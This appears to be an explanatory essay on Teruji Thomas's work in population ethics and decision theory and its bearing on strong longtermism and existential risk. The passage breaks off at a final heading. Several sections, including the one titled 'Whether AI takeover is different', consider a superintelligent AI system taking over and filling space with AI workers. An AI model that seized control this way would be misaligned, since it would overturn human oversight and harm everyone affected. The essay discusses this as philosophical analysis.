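# Teruji Thomas's influence on the case for longtermism and for reducing existential risk

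## Thomas's papers and the argument for longtermism

Longtermism is the view that what we should do depends largely on effects on the far future. Strong longtermism is the view that it depends mainly on those effects. Much of the discussion concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, names nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence as major sources of this risk. If strong longtermism is right, reducing existential risk may matter more than almost anything a government or donor could do for people alive today. Whether it is right depends on empirical estimates, ethics and decision theory. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has worked mainly on the last two.

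According to his Oxford faculty profile, Thomas took a PhD in mathematics at the University of Chicago in 2006, held research fellowships at Oxford and Edinburgh, and completed a second doctorate, in philosophy, at Oxford in 2016. He has been a senior research fellow at Oxford since 2018. He worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, impartially understood, and closed at the end of July 2025. His three main papers on questions that matter to longtermism are *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2023), which he wrote alone, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), with Nick Beckstead, and *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), with Christian Tarsney. GPI also employed Tarsney, as well as the leading defenders of strong longtermism and one of its most persistent critics, so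 much of the debate took place among colleagues.

### The size of the future and our power over it

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, gave the argument its standard form, which has three steps. First, the future may hold vastly more people than the present. Second, we can change the odds that those people will exist, or that their lives will go well. Third, value grows with the number of good lives, and expected value should guide choice, so even a small change in the odds can outweigh large benefits to people now. They define "the far future" as everything from about a century after the decision onwards. Their conclusion covers the most important decisions facing us today, such as how a society or a philanthropist should spend money and which career a graduate should choose. They hold that, in these decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also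 near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill first estimate the number of future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, a span they take from other mammalian species. At ten billion lives a century, that makes 10¹⁴ future lives. Settling the solar system would raise the number to about 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way would raise it to 10³⁶, or to 10⁴⁵ if conscious digital minds are possible. The expected number of future lives is the average across the possible scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, and the largest scenarios dominate it. Someone who gives a 0.01% chance to biological humans filling the Milky Way must add 10³² lives to the expected total, whatever they think about the smaller scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They also run the argument on a low estimate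 of 10¹⁸ and on a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

The effects of most actions probably fade within a few decades, and if all our influence on the future faded that quickly, the future's size would make no practical difference. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that, once reached, can be expected to last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Control of civilisation by a superintelligent AI system, or by a dictator who uses one to entrench an ideology, might be another. If the world could soon settle into either a better or a worse persistent state, and we can change how likely each is, the effect of our action lasts as long as the state does.

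Surveys of experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1–10%. To be conservative, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. On these figures, the $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, and each $100 of it lowers the chance by one in a trillion. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, spending $100 is then equivalent to saving a trillion lives.

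Their comparison is with insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They make similar calculations for finding the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics.

| Expected lives per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
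| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only the AI example beats bednets in every column, and it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1% figure is their own judgement. They also calculate that with only 10¹⁴ expected future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and spending that removes 0.001% of that chance, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets do. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but grant that this is contentious. All these figures date from June 2021, when only one major foundation had AI risk as a key focus and spent under $30 million a year on it. They treat this neglect as crucial to their case, and say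 they are not sure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. The paper has since become a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

David Thorstad, the third of those editors and a former GPI researcher, disputes how large the future is expected to be and how much we gain by changing the odds, while accepting his opponents' ethics and decision theory for the sake of argument. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) supposes that each century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as a single century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, counting this century and all that may follow.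 The level of risk therefore cancels out, leaving a gain of f × v, so even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century of life. The gain can be larger only if the danger is temporary. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, a 10% cut now is worth 16 centuries, but if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting an early fall in risk unconvincing.

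Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, replies that a constant rate is the wrong model for AI. Asteroids and nuclear weapons are ongoing threats, whereas the arrival of superintelligence may be a transition we go through once, or never if such systems turn out to be impossible. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other dangers, a possibility that Thorstad sets aside in a footnote as too difficult to treat in a single paper. Rendall thinks we could reasonably give a 5–10% chance to some development that secures our long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he answered that the figure was his subjective judgement. His argument works even with a low figure, because a 5% chance of a very long future still gives one-twentieth of the expected lives that certainty would. But spending on risk reduction must then raise that 5% chance, which is harder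 than postponing extinction by a century or two.

### What the extra lives are worth

Someone could agree with longtermists on all of this and still reject their conclusion, because whether a large number of possible lives gives us a reason to act depends on which views about value and chance we accept. Greaves and MacAskill first state their argument by assuming two views on which it does, and later ask how far they can relax those assumptions.

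One is that we should rank options by expected value, the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of saving 300 people then counts for as much as saving three people for certain. The other is totalism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, counting the welfare of any extra people created. If ten people each have a welfare of 10, adding five people with a welfare of 4 raises the total from 100 to 120. For a totalist, this is exactly as good as raising each of the original ten to 12. Together, the two views imply that reducing extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives, even on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives.

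The sum also assumes that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend this assumption, holding that the moral importance of an event does not depend on its date. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument would fail if future welfare were discounted even modestly just for being in the future. Most moral philosophers reject such a discount.

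The main rivals to totalism are person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy. On a person-affecting view, their decision makes nothing worse, because no child exists who could be worse off. The same reasoning applies to the unborn generations that extinction would prevent. The deaths of people already alive would still count, so counting only those deaths gives a rough measure of how much the argument depends on totalism. If an AI catastrophe killed all of the roughly eight billion people now living, the 2021 figures would imply 0.008 lives saved per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. With a 5% risk in place of the deliberately low 0.1%, the result would be 0.4 lives, about sixteen times what bednets achieve. On either estimate, the two interventions have broadly similar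 value, and the factor of trillions comes entirely from people who do not yet exist. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the far-future case for preventing extinction may rest on controversial views such as totalism, and they give AI a separate role in their argument because an AI catastrophe need not leave the future empty.

The argument also has to move from the claim that an outcome would be better to the claim that we must bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill rely here on the premise that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition applies and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think this premise holds on any plausible moral theory. A critic can answer that only some kinds of value create duties, and that the value of lives that would not otherwise exist does not.

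Thomas's three main papers all belong to this part of the argument, and none of them estimates how many people the future will hold or how much a billion dollars lowers a risk. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* is about whether we must create good lives, particularly when we are unsure who will exist. The paper with Beckstead is about whether a tiny chance of enormous value should guide us, which matters for longtermism because any one donor's contribution is so unlikely to make the difference. The paper with Tarsney is about whether the value of a life depends on who else exists. According to totalism, it does not, which is why Greaves and MacAskill can calculate the value of the near future and the far future separately and add them up.

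Some of Thomas's other work concerns the probability of extinction. The Global Priorities Institute lists his papers on the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in human history is evidence that the end may be relatively near, and on the "anthropic shadow", the suggestion that we underestimate some dangers because nobody survives to observe the worst outcomes. These papers bear on empirical estimates of extinction risk, but they are separate from the results on value and choice in his three main papers.

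Greaves and MacAskill use Thomas's work in two ways. In discussing person-affecting views, they note that the usual versions do not say how to handle risk, and they refer the reader to a 2019 paper in which Thomas explores several possibilities. Their argument does not depend on that paper, but their treatment of tiny probabilities does depend on his work. They describe the worry that expected value gives too much weight to minute chances of huge gains as one of the most plausible ways their case might fail. They tentatively dismiss this worry, first because they conclude from a 2020 version of the paper by Beckstead and Thomas that the drawbacks of avoiding the problem might be too great.

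## The Asymmetry, extinction and AI risk

Many people who reject totalism are drawn to the Asymmetry, the view that we ought not to create bad lives but are not required to create good ones. In a September 2019 talk, Thomas described the usual motive for it, which is that someone we create with a bad life has a complaint against us, but if we don't create someone who would have been happy, nobody exists to complain. On this view, we may let humanity die out rather than bring about a future with 10²⁰ flourishing people, so long as the choice doesn't affect anyone who will exist either way.

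In its usual form, the Asymmetry covers only choices in which we know whether the new lives would be good or bad. Real decisions about extinction change how likely it is, and often leave people alive now definitely worse off. Totalists can use expected value to make such decisions, but defenders of the Asymmetry had no comparable method. In the working-paper version of *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) wrote that he knew of no worked-out view that combined the Asymmetry with a plausible account of uncertainty, and he set out to supply one.

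### Why minimising expected harm fails

The best-known way to develop the Asymmetry is to minimise harm. An option's harm to a person is how much better off they could have been under the available option that is best for them, with non-existence counting as zero. We choose the option with the smallest total harm to the people who exist under it. This rule matches the Asymmetry when the only choice is whether to create one person, Eve. Creating her with a welfare of −1 does one unit of harm, because she could have had zero. Creating her with a welfare of 1 does no harm, and neither does not creating her.

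Thomas gives a counterexample to minimising expected harm, the obvious extension to risky choices. Suppose a coin toss settles how Eve's life will go if she is created. She gets a welfare of 100 on heads or tails, and −1 in the extremely unlikely event that the coin lands on its edge. Creating Eve has a tiny expected harm and not creating her has none, so the rule forbids creating her. Any child might have a slightly bad life, so the rule amounts to a radical opposition to having children.

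Thomas considers two repairs. We could compare each person's expected welfare under the different options, still counting non-existence as zero. But then we harm a happy person by not creating her, and the view moves back towards totalism. Alternatively, we could compare expected welfare on the condition that the person exists. Suppose we must choose between Eve certainly living at −10 and Eve having a minute chance of living at −11 and otherwise never existing. Since −10 is better than −11, under this rule we should choose the option that guarantees her a bad life.

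### Three principles and a theorem

Thomas's own solution begins with three principles about when two choices must receive the same verdict. None of them mentions the Asymmetry.

Personwise Supervenience applies when we compare two choices, each between two options. A person's prospects in a choice are the chances of each possible pair of results, such as a 50% chance of getting 5 under one option where the other would have given 9. If everyone has the same prospects in both choices, we must treat the choices alike, whether or not people's good and bad luck coincide. Statewise Supervenience is a form of impartiality. For each way the world might turn out, it matters how many people face each pair of results, but not which people. According to Scale Invariance, what we should choose doesn't change if everyone is given the same number of exact copies.

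Thomas uses these principles to prove the Supervenience Theorem. Once we have settled what to choose when every outcome is certain, the principles determine what to choose in all other cases. It is also enough to settle what to choose when only one person might exist.

Suppose we could create Eve and Cain with a welfare of 10 each and Abel with −1. Now let a fair three-way lottery decide which of them gets the bad life. By Statewise Supervenience, the verdict must stay the same, because every outcome still contains two lives at 10 and one at −1. Each person now has a one-in-three chance of the bad life. By Personwise Supervenience, we can keep those chances but make the outcomes match, so that all three people live at 10 or all three live at −1. By Scale Invariance, we can then replace the three matching people with one. Creating a population in which a third of the people have slightly bad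 lives must therefore receive the same verdict as creating one person with a one-in-three chance of a slightly bad life.

So anyone who thinks it wrong to create Eve because the coin might land on its edge must also think it wrong to continue the human race if even a tiny share of future people would have bad lives. Thomas rejects both conclusions. He thinks we may create people whose lives would be good in expectation, and likewise a group whose lives would be good on average.

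The theorem does not favour any particular moral theory. If we maximise total welfare when outcomes are certain, we must maximise expected total welfare when they are not. If we maximise average welfare, we must maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people. Thomas pointed out in his talk that this ratio is not the expected value of anything. The proof covers only choices with finitely many possible outcomes and rational probabilities, but he thinks this restriction makes no difference in practice.

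The three principles are more open to dispute. An egalitarian may care whether people do well or badly together, which Personwise Supervenience disregards. Another doubt, about Statewise Supervenience, is more closely related to the Asymmetry. Suppose we have two options: one creates Eve with a welfare of 1 if a coin lands heads, and the other creates her with a welfare of 10 if it lands tails. We might choose the second for Eve's sake. Statewise Supervenience requires the same verdict even when the life at 10 would go to someone else, so that nobody in particular gains. Thomas replies that we are often unsure who future people will be, and that the same choice can fit either description depending on how we label those people. Anyone who rejects the principle has to explain which labels are right. He offers the principle as a working hypothesis.

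### Four versions of the Asymmetry

The theorem leaves open what we should do when outcomes are certain, and Thomas identifies two main disagreements. One is about the non-identity problem. Suppose we can create either Eve with a welfare of 1 or a different person with a welfare of 10. On wide views we must create the better-off person, and on narrow views we may create either. Most people's intuitions favour the wide verdict, but Thomas takes seriously a counterexample from the philosopher David Boonin. It does not seem wrong to breed a horse with a good but modest life when one could have created a human with a better life.

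The other disagreement is about whether we may create good lives when doing so makes people who exist anyway worse off. For example, Adam has a welfare of 10, and creating two more people with a welfare of 9 each would reduce his to 9. Hard views forbid creating them, while soft views permit it. Thomas did not take sides in 2019, but his principles count against the hard view. By the steps set out above, they imply the same verdict in Adam's case as in a choice between giving Eve a one-in-three chance of living at 10 and making it certain that she lives at 9. A defender of the hard view must therefore say that we ought to choose the one-in-three chance. Thomas finds it more plausible that we may choose either. He also finds it puzzling that extra good lives could justify creating some bad lives, as in the case of Eve, Cain and Abel, but not making Adam slightly worse off.

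Combining the two disagreements gives four views. Thomas considers the narrow, soft view the most natural in theory, and its formula for the strength of our reasons to choose option *x* over option *y* is

R(x/y) = [N + B] offset by G

Here N is the difference between the options in the expected welfare of necessary people, who exist under both. B is the difference in the expected welfare of contingent people with bad lives, who exist under only one option, and G is the same difference for contingent people with good lives. If R is positive we ought to choose *x*, if it is negative we ought to choose *y*, and if it is zero we may choose either. "Offset" means that G can cancel some or all of the sum in brackets when the two have opposite signs, but cannot change its sign. When they have the same sign, G has no effect. The good lives of contingent people can therefore justify a choice but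 never require it.

### Preventing extinction or improving a drab future

Thomas applies his four views to a simplified choice about humanity's future. By default, a great future is very likely, but there are two small and equal risks: extinction, and a "drab" future with as many people as the great one but where life is on average barely worth living. We can leave things as they are, replace extinction with a great future, or replace the drab future with a great one that has different people in it. Either replacement would leave people alive now worse off.

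He gives no figures, but simple ones illustrate the formula. Suppose that, in probability-weighted terms, either intervention lowers present people's welfare by 10, a great future adds 1,000, and the drab future contains 50 in good lives and −50 in bad ones.

If we prevent extinction, present people lose 10 and the number of bad lives does not change, so the sum in brackets is −10. The extra 1,000 in good lives cancels this loss but cannot raise R above 0, so R is 0. It is therefore permissible either to prevent extinction or to do nothing.

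If we improve the drab future, present people again lose 10, but the bad lives disappear, which is a gain of 50, so the sum is 40. Good lives also increase by 950, but this adds nothing, so R is 40 and we ought to improve the drab future rather than do nothing.

In a choice between the two interventions, the costs to present people are equal. Improving the drab future avoids the 50 in bad lives, but preventing extinction leaves 50 more in good lives, because the drab future's good lives remain possible. These cancel out, so R is 0. When all three options are available, it is therefore wrong to do nothing, but either intervention is permissible.

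On other views, the verdicts on pairs of options can run in a circle, with one option beating another, which beats a third, which beats the first. Thomas deals with this by borrowing a method from the voting theorist Markus Schulze, since majorities in elections can run in circles too. An option is ruled out if a chain of sufficiently strong reasons leads from it to some other option and no equally strong chain leads back. With the same figures, the four views give these results:

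| View | Prevent extinction over doing nothing | Improve drab future over doing nothing | Improve drab future over preventing extinction | What we may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | 0 | 40 | 0 | Either intervention |
| Narrow, hard | −10 | 40 | 0 | Only improving the drab future |
| Wide, soft | 0 | 990 | 0 | Either intervention |
| Wide, hard | −10 | 990 | 500 | Only improving the drab future |

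The wide views give 990 because they treat the people in the great future as if they were the people in the drab one, but far better off. On the narrow, hard view, the two interventions tie when compared directly. But preventing extinction is worse than doing nothing, which is worse than improving the drab future, and these two comparisons together rule out preventing extinction.

None of the four views requires us to prevent extinction, and Thomas thinks it would be difficult to adjust the example so that any of them did. This seriously weakens the case of longtermists who rely on the number of future lives. But all four views rule out doing nothing, which Thomas finds surprising, especially for the narrow, soft view, because that view is permissive.

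On the narrow views, that result depends on the assumption that the total badness of the bad lives in a drab future, weighted by the probability of that future, exceeds the loss to present people. It easily could. If one in a billion of 10²⁰ people had a bad life, there would be 100 billion bad lives, more than ten times the present population. But if everyone in the drab future had a life worth living, the narrow, soft view would permit us to do nothing, and the narrow, hard view would require us to do nothing. On the wide views, we should still improve the drab future.

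The narrow, hard view also depends on when good lives offset bad ones. Thomas first compares the bad lives in the two options, and then lets the difference in good lives offset the result. If each option's good lives offset its own bad lives first, the bad lives in the drab future would no longer count, and we would be required to do nothing. Thomas tentatively rejects this alternative because it would permit creating one person at 5 and another at −1 when we could have created just one person, at 5.

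The abstract of the 2022 published version mentions only two theories, which differ on the non-identity problem. But Elliott Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), credits the published paper with all four. The abstract also mentions new arguments that creating good lives can justify, but not require, doing harm. Thomas had thus moved from neutrality towards the soft view, on which we may, but need not, make sacrifices to prevent extinction.

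### Whether AI takeover is different

Greaves and MacAskill accept that, on person-affecting views, extinction in itself is at worst neutral. They argue that a takeover by a superintelligent AI system is different because it would probably not leave the universe empty. More resources and a large workforce would help with almost any goal, so the system would have reason to settle other star systems and fill them with workers, most or all of them AIs. Preventing a takeover would then improve the lives in a future that would be populous either way, and they think almost any plausible theory of population ethics supports doing that. The argument would hold even if it were bad on balance for civilisation to continue.

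This depends on the AI workers being capable of welfare. Greaves and MacAskill think there are reasons to expect this, since leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for digital consciousness. If those theories are wrong, a takeover that killed everyone would be equivalent to extinction, and Thomas's views would require us to prevent it only for the sake of people alive now.

The argument also depends on whether it matters who the future beings are, since the AIs that existed after a takeover would not be the people who would have lived otherwise. This does not matter on Thomas's wide views, and Greaves and MacAskill likewise expect wide views to agree with totalism about AI catastrophes. It can matter a great deal on Thomas's narrow views. If the AIs had lives worth living but far worse than those our descendants would have had, the welfare of future beings would give us no reason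 on these views to prevent the takeover, just as it gives us no reason to prevent a drab future that contains no bad lives. The harm to people alive now would still count, and if many of the AIs suffered, their suffering would count in full.

Greaves and MacAskill reject "narrow" views, but they use the word for views on which we cannot compare two outcomes unless exactly the same people exist in both. On Thomas's narrow views, we can compare outcomes containing different people, and the one with more suffering is worse, other things being equal, so this objection does not apply. The AI argument therefore succeeds on wide views, but on Thomas's narrow views it succeeds only if a takeover would lead to enough bad lives. Someone unsure which of these views is right has most reason to work on preventing futures that contain a great deal of suffering. Thomas made a similar recommendation at the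 end of his 2019 talk, saying that a great many views would support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

### Objections to the Asymmetry

Longtermists can also argue that the Asymmetry is false, as MacAskill does in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a passage quoted by Crooked Timber (2023), a group blog, he writes that our view of population ethics heavily affects how bad we think the end of civilisation would be. His main argument is that any good reason for thinking it bad to create a life of suffering would also be a good reason for thinking it good to create a flourishing life. He also appeals to his intuition that the world is at least a little better because of the existence of happy children who go on to live rewarding lives.

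Magnus Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022) replies that many arguments support only the claim about suffering. One is that suffering is a problem for the person who suffers, whereas missing pleasure is not a problem if nobody is deprived of it. Another is that happiness may be just the absence of cravings and other troubles, in which case creating a happy person adds nothing of positive value. Vinding also thinks the example of the children is ambiguous, because they already exist and a defender of the Asymmetry can agree that their lives should continue to go well. Vinding does not cite Thomas, but the idea of complaints that Thomas described in his talk supports the same reply. It explains why creating a bad life is wrong without implying any duty to create a good one, so MacAskill's claim about "any" argument is too strong.

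They also disagree about what most people think. MacAskill cites a survey in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. Vinding points out that participants in the same study thought, on average, that a population was better than no population only if it had at least three happy people for every unhappy one. In a pilot study that asked about creating a new world, the median answer was 100 to one. One of the study's researchers, commenting on Vinding's post, warned against drawing strong conclusions because the wording of the question affected the answers so much.

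Vinding objects, more fundamentally, that no amount of happiness may be able to make up for extreme suffering. This counts against both Thomas's formulas and totalism, because both let good lives offset bad ones unit for unit. In the worked example, preventing extinction ties with improving the drab future only because 50 in good lives cancels 50 in bad ones. Without that offset, we would be required to improve the drab future.

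Thornley objects to person-affecting views in general, borrowing the terms "hard", "soft", "wide" and "narrow" from Thomas. One objection, which Thornley credits to a referee, is that if humanity would die out unless someone endured the small pain of scratching their finger, soft views would permit them to refuse and hard views would require them to. Thomas has only a partial answer, which is that his theories are about welfare and humanity's survival may matter for other reasons.

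Thornley's main argument concerns fission, an imaginary operation that splits one person into two. Anna can live a life with a welfare of 80, or live a shorter life with a welfare of 70 and then split into Lefty and Righty, who each keep her memories and character and have a welfare of 100. If Lefty and Righty count as extra people, the split is wrong on the hard view, even though it seems much better for Anna, who is connected to both of them in every way that could matter. If they do not count as extra people, their welfare counts in full, and the view faces the familiar problems of totalism. We might have to split everyone into a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. And if humans reproduced by splitting, the present generation might have to give up nearly everything good in their lives for an eight-in-ten-million chance of a long future.

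One compromise is to give Lefty and Righty half weight each. Thornley tests it on a split in which Anna gets 10 and Lefty and Righty get 60 each. With half weights the total is 70, which is less than the 80 she would get without splitting. But a split that gave Anna 10, Lefty 90 and Righty 10 would seem better for Anna than not splitting, since Lefty's share alone brings her total to 100 and Righty's good life does her no harm. The more equal split, at 60 each, seems better still. The compromise therefore rules out an option that is better for Anna.

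A commenter on the forum post announcing Thornley's paper suggested giving full weight only to the best-off person who results from a split. The totals would then be 80 without a split, 100 for the unequal split and 70 for the equal one, so Anna should choose the unequal split. The commenter also argued that splitting everyone into people with barely good lives would not be as bad as Thornley thinks, because it would be worse for nobody. In the commenter's view, any mistake lies in adding up welfare within a single life, which also implies that an extremely long and barely pleasant life is better than a wonderful life of normal length.

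Thornley anticipates this last reply and answers that any new method of adding up welfare would help totalists just as much. That is a fair answer, but it means that the fission cases weaken one motive for person-affecting views without showing that the views are false. The Supervenience Theorem is not affected, since totalists can accept it too. Thornley also admits to having no further arguments on whether demanding huge sacrifices for our own future branches is as implausible as demanding them for strangers. Thornley thinks most of the implausibility in both cases comes from the size of the sacrifice and the tiny chance that it will achieve anything.

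## Tiny chances of enormous value

A single donor's gift will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Someone who maximises expected value may still favour giving, because the tiny chance of success is multiplied by a very large number of lives. Many people who accept that future lives count still think this reasoning is mistaken. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but if we take it, the thousand people will die and we will almost certainly save no one.

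### A chain of good trades

It is surprisingly hard to reject all such gambles. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further trade also multiplies the prize by 10 and the chance of winning by 0.999.

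| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, since it makes the prize ten times larger and barely lowers the chance of winning it. But after 10,000 trades, the chance of winning anything is about 4.5 in 100,000, and after 50,000 the person is almost certain to die that night.

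We could accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This leads to recklessness, which most other writers call fanaticism. On this view, for any sure good, however large, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize would make the gamble better. Or we could say that at least one of the trades is not an improvement. This is timidity, the view that a slight drop in the chance of winning sometimes outweighs any increase in the prize, however strictly we define "slight". Or we could deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

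These three options are the only ones. If we are not timid, some larger prize will always make up for a slightly lower chance, so we can reduce the chance in small steps as far as we like. Transitivity then implies that the last gamble is better than the sure thing we began with. The argument does not assume that we should maximise expected value, and it applies to any good that can come in unlimited amounts, such as lives saved or created.

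The paper's main ideas come from a chapter of Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, as Thomas said in a recorded talk also titled *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Thomas was responsible for most of the revisions and new ideas in the published version.

For people who maximise expected value, the choice between recklessness and timidity depends on whether value has an upper limit. Totalism sets no limit on the value of creating good lives, so totalists who maximise expected value are reckless. Someone who wants to be timid can set an upper limit on value, be extremely averse to risk, or ignore very small probabilities.

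### The costs of timidity

Francis argues in *Summary*, a short account of the paper written for GPI, that timidity is much harder to accept when we are choosing for others, even if it may seem reasonable when only our own lifespan is at stake. Suppose a raffle gives us a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person would not accept a 9.9% chance instead, however many lives it could save. But suppose the prize changes in steps. After the first step, winning saves 10,000 people in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. After the second, it saves 100,000 and 998. Each step multiplies the first number by ten and reduces the second by one. After 1,000 steps, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise save nobody. If every step is an improvement, this raffle is better than the original, and the timid person is wrong to refuse it.

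Timidity also makes our choices depend on events that we cannot affect. In Thomas's talk, the example is a cosmic coin toss at the beginning of the universe. The chance that the coin landed on its edge is one trillionth of the chance that it landed heads. With illustrative numbers, the two options lead to these populations:

| | Heads | Edge | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
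| Option B | 1 million + 1 million trillion | 0 | 0 |

Option B offers vastly more people with a very slightly lower probability. A timid person must say, in some case of this form, that B is no better than A. Suppose this is such a case, and that the first million people in the "heads" column live in a distant galaxy and will exist whatever we choose. We are then choosing between creating a million people if the coin landed on its edge and creating a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The second is obviously better, but the timid person has to deny this because of the people in the distant galaxy.

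Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, accepts the trilemma but criticises this argument. It seems to rely on separability, the principle that people whom a choice leaves unaffected make no difference to which option is better. Russell shows that separability leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates two people if this happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one person fewer: one, three, seven and so on. W is clearly better than either, so by separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin can line up the results like this:

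| | Extra coin heads: first, second, third toss | Extra coin tails: first, second, third toss |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| X | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15 |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| W and W together | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |

The two combinations create the same number of people whatever happens, so neither can be better. Russell concludes that we should also be less confident about separability in the distant-galaxy case. Limiting the principle to gambles with finitely many possible results removes the contradiction and still supports recklessness, but Russell doubts that we have any reason to believe the limited principle that isn't equally a reason to believe the full one. Beckstead and Thomas say that modest violations of separability may be acceptable and object only to dramatic ones. Russell's objection weakens their argument, but the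 galaxy case involves only three possible results, and one can judge B better there without accepting any general principle. Russell does not choose between recklessness and timidity.

The timid theories that people have actually proposed have other problems too. Suppose value has an upper limit and 10¹⁰ years of happy life comes very close to it. If a coin toss will give us either those years or an hour of misery, we should then refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so would add one second to the misery. This is extremely risk-averse, even though the probabilities are ordinary.

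An upper limit on value does not even rule out favouring long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was just as good, but cannot exclude a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that benefits a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true could therefore be better than one that benefits everyone alive if the past was good. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a doctoral thesis that Thomas co-supervised, Kosonen (2022) adds that if we combine such limits with summing welfare, we will sometimes have to choose a gamble that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

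### The costs of recklessness

A reckless person can construct a gamble that is better than every one of its own possible results. An example is the St Petersburg game, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end. Each prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite. Suppose a reckless person has tickets for two separate plays of such a game. Whatever the second ticket turned out to be worth, they would rather have the first before it is played. But the first cannot be better, since the tickets are exactly alike. Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem arises for all reckless theories, whether or not they use expected value, unless we give up the even more basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

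Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of some huge finite prize beats a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must beat it too. Suppose our descendants could use their resources to build a utopia, and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If they are reckless, they will probably still use nearly everything they have to look for infinite value, and never stop. In the near term, recklessness may change little about what we should do, because helping civilisation survive and flourish might also be the best way to reach infinite value, if that is possible. But it would change our reasons. The main reason to prevent climate change might be that people could then eventually find a way to achieve infinite good.

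Being unsure whether recklessness is correct may not keep us from being reckless. Suppose we apply expected utility theory to our uncertainty about ethics, and accept any ranking shared by all the theories we take seriously. Our overall scale of value must then be a weighted sum of the scales those theories use. If one of them has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so even the slightest confidence in a reckless theory makes us reckless. Beckstead and Thomas think one could reasonably treat this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way.

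Beckstead and Thomas do not choose between timidity and recklessness. They are not inclined to give up transitivity either, but they think it would be fair to become more confident in that option, since their paper raises new problems only for timidity and recklessness.

### How tiny are the chances?

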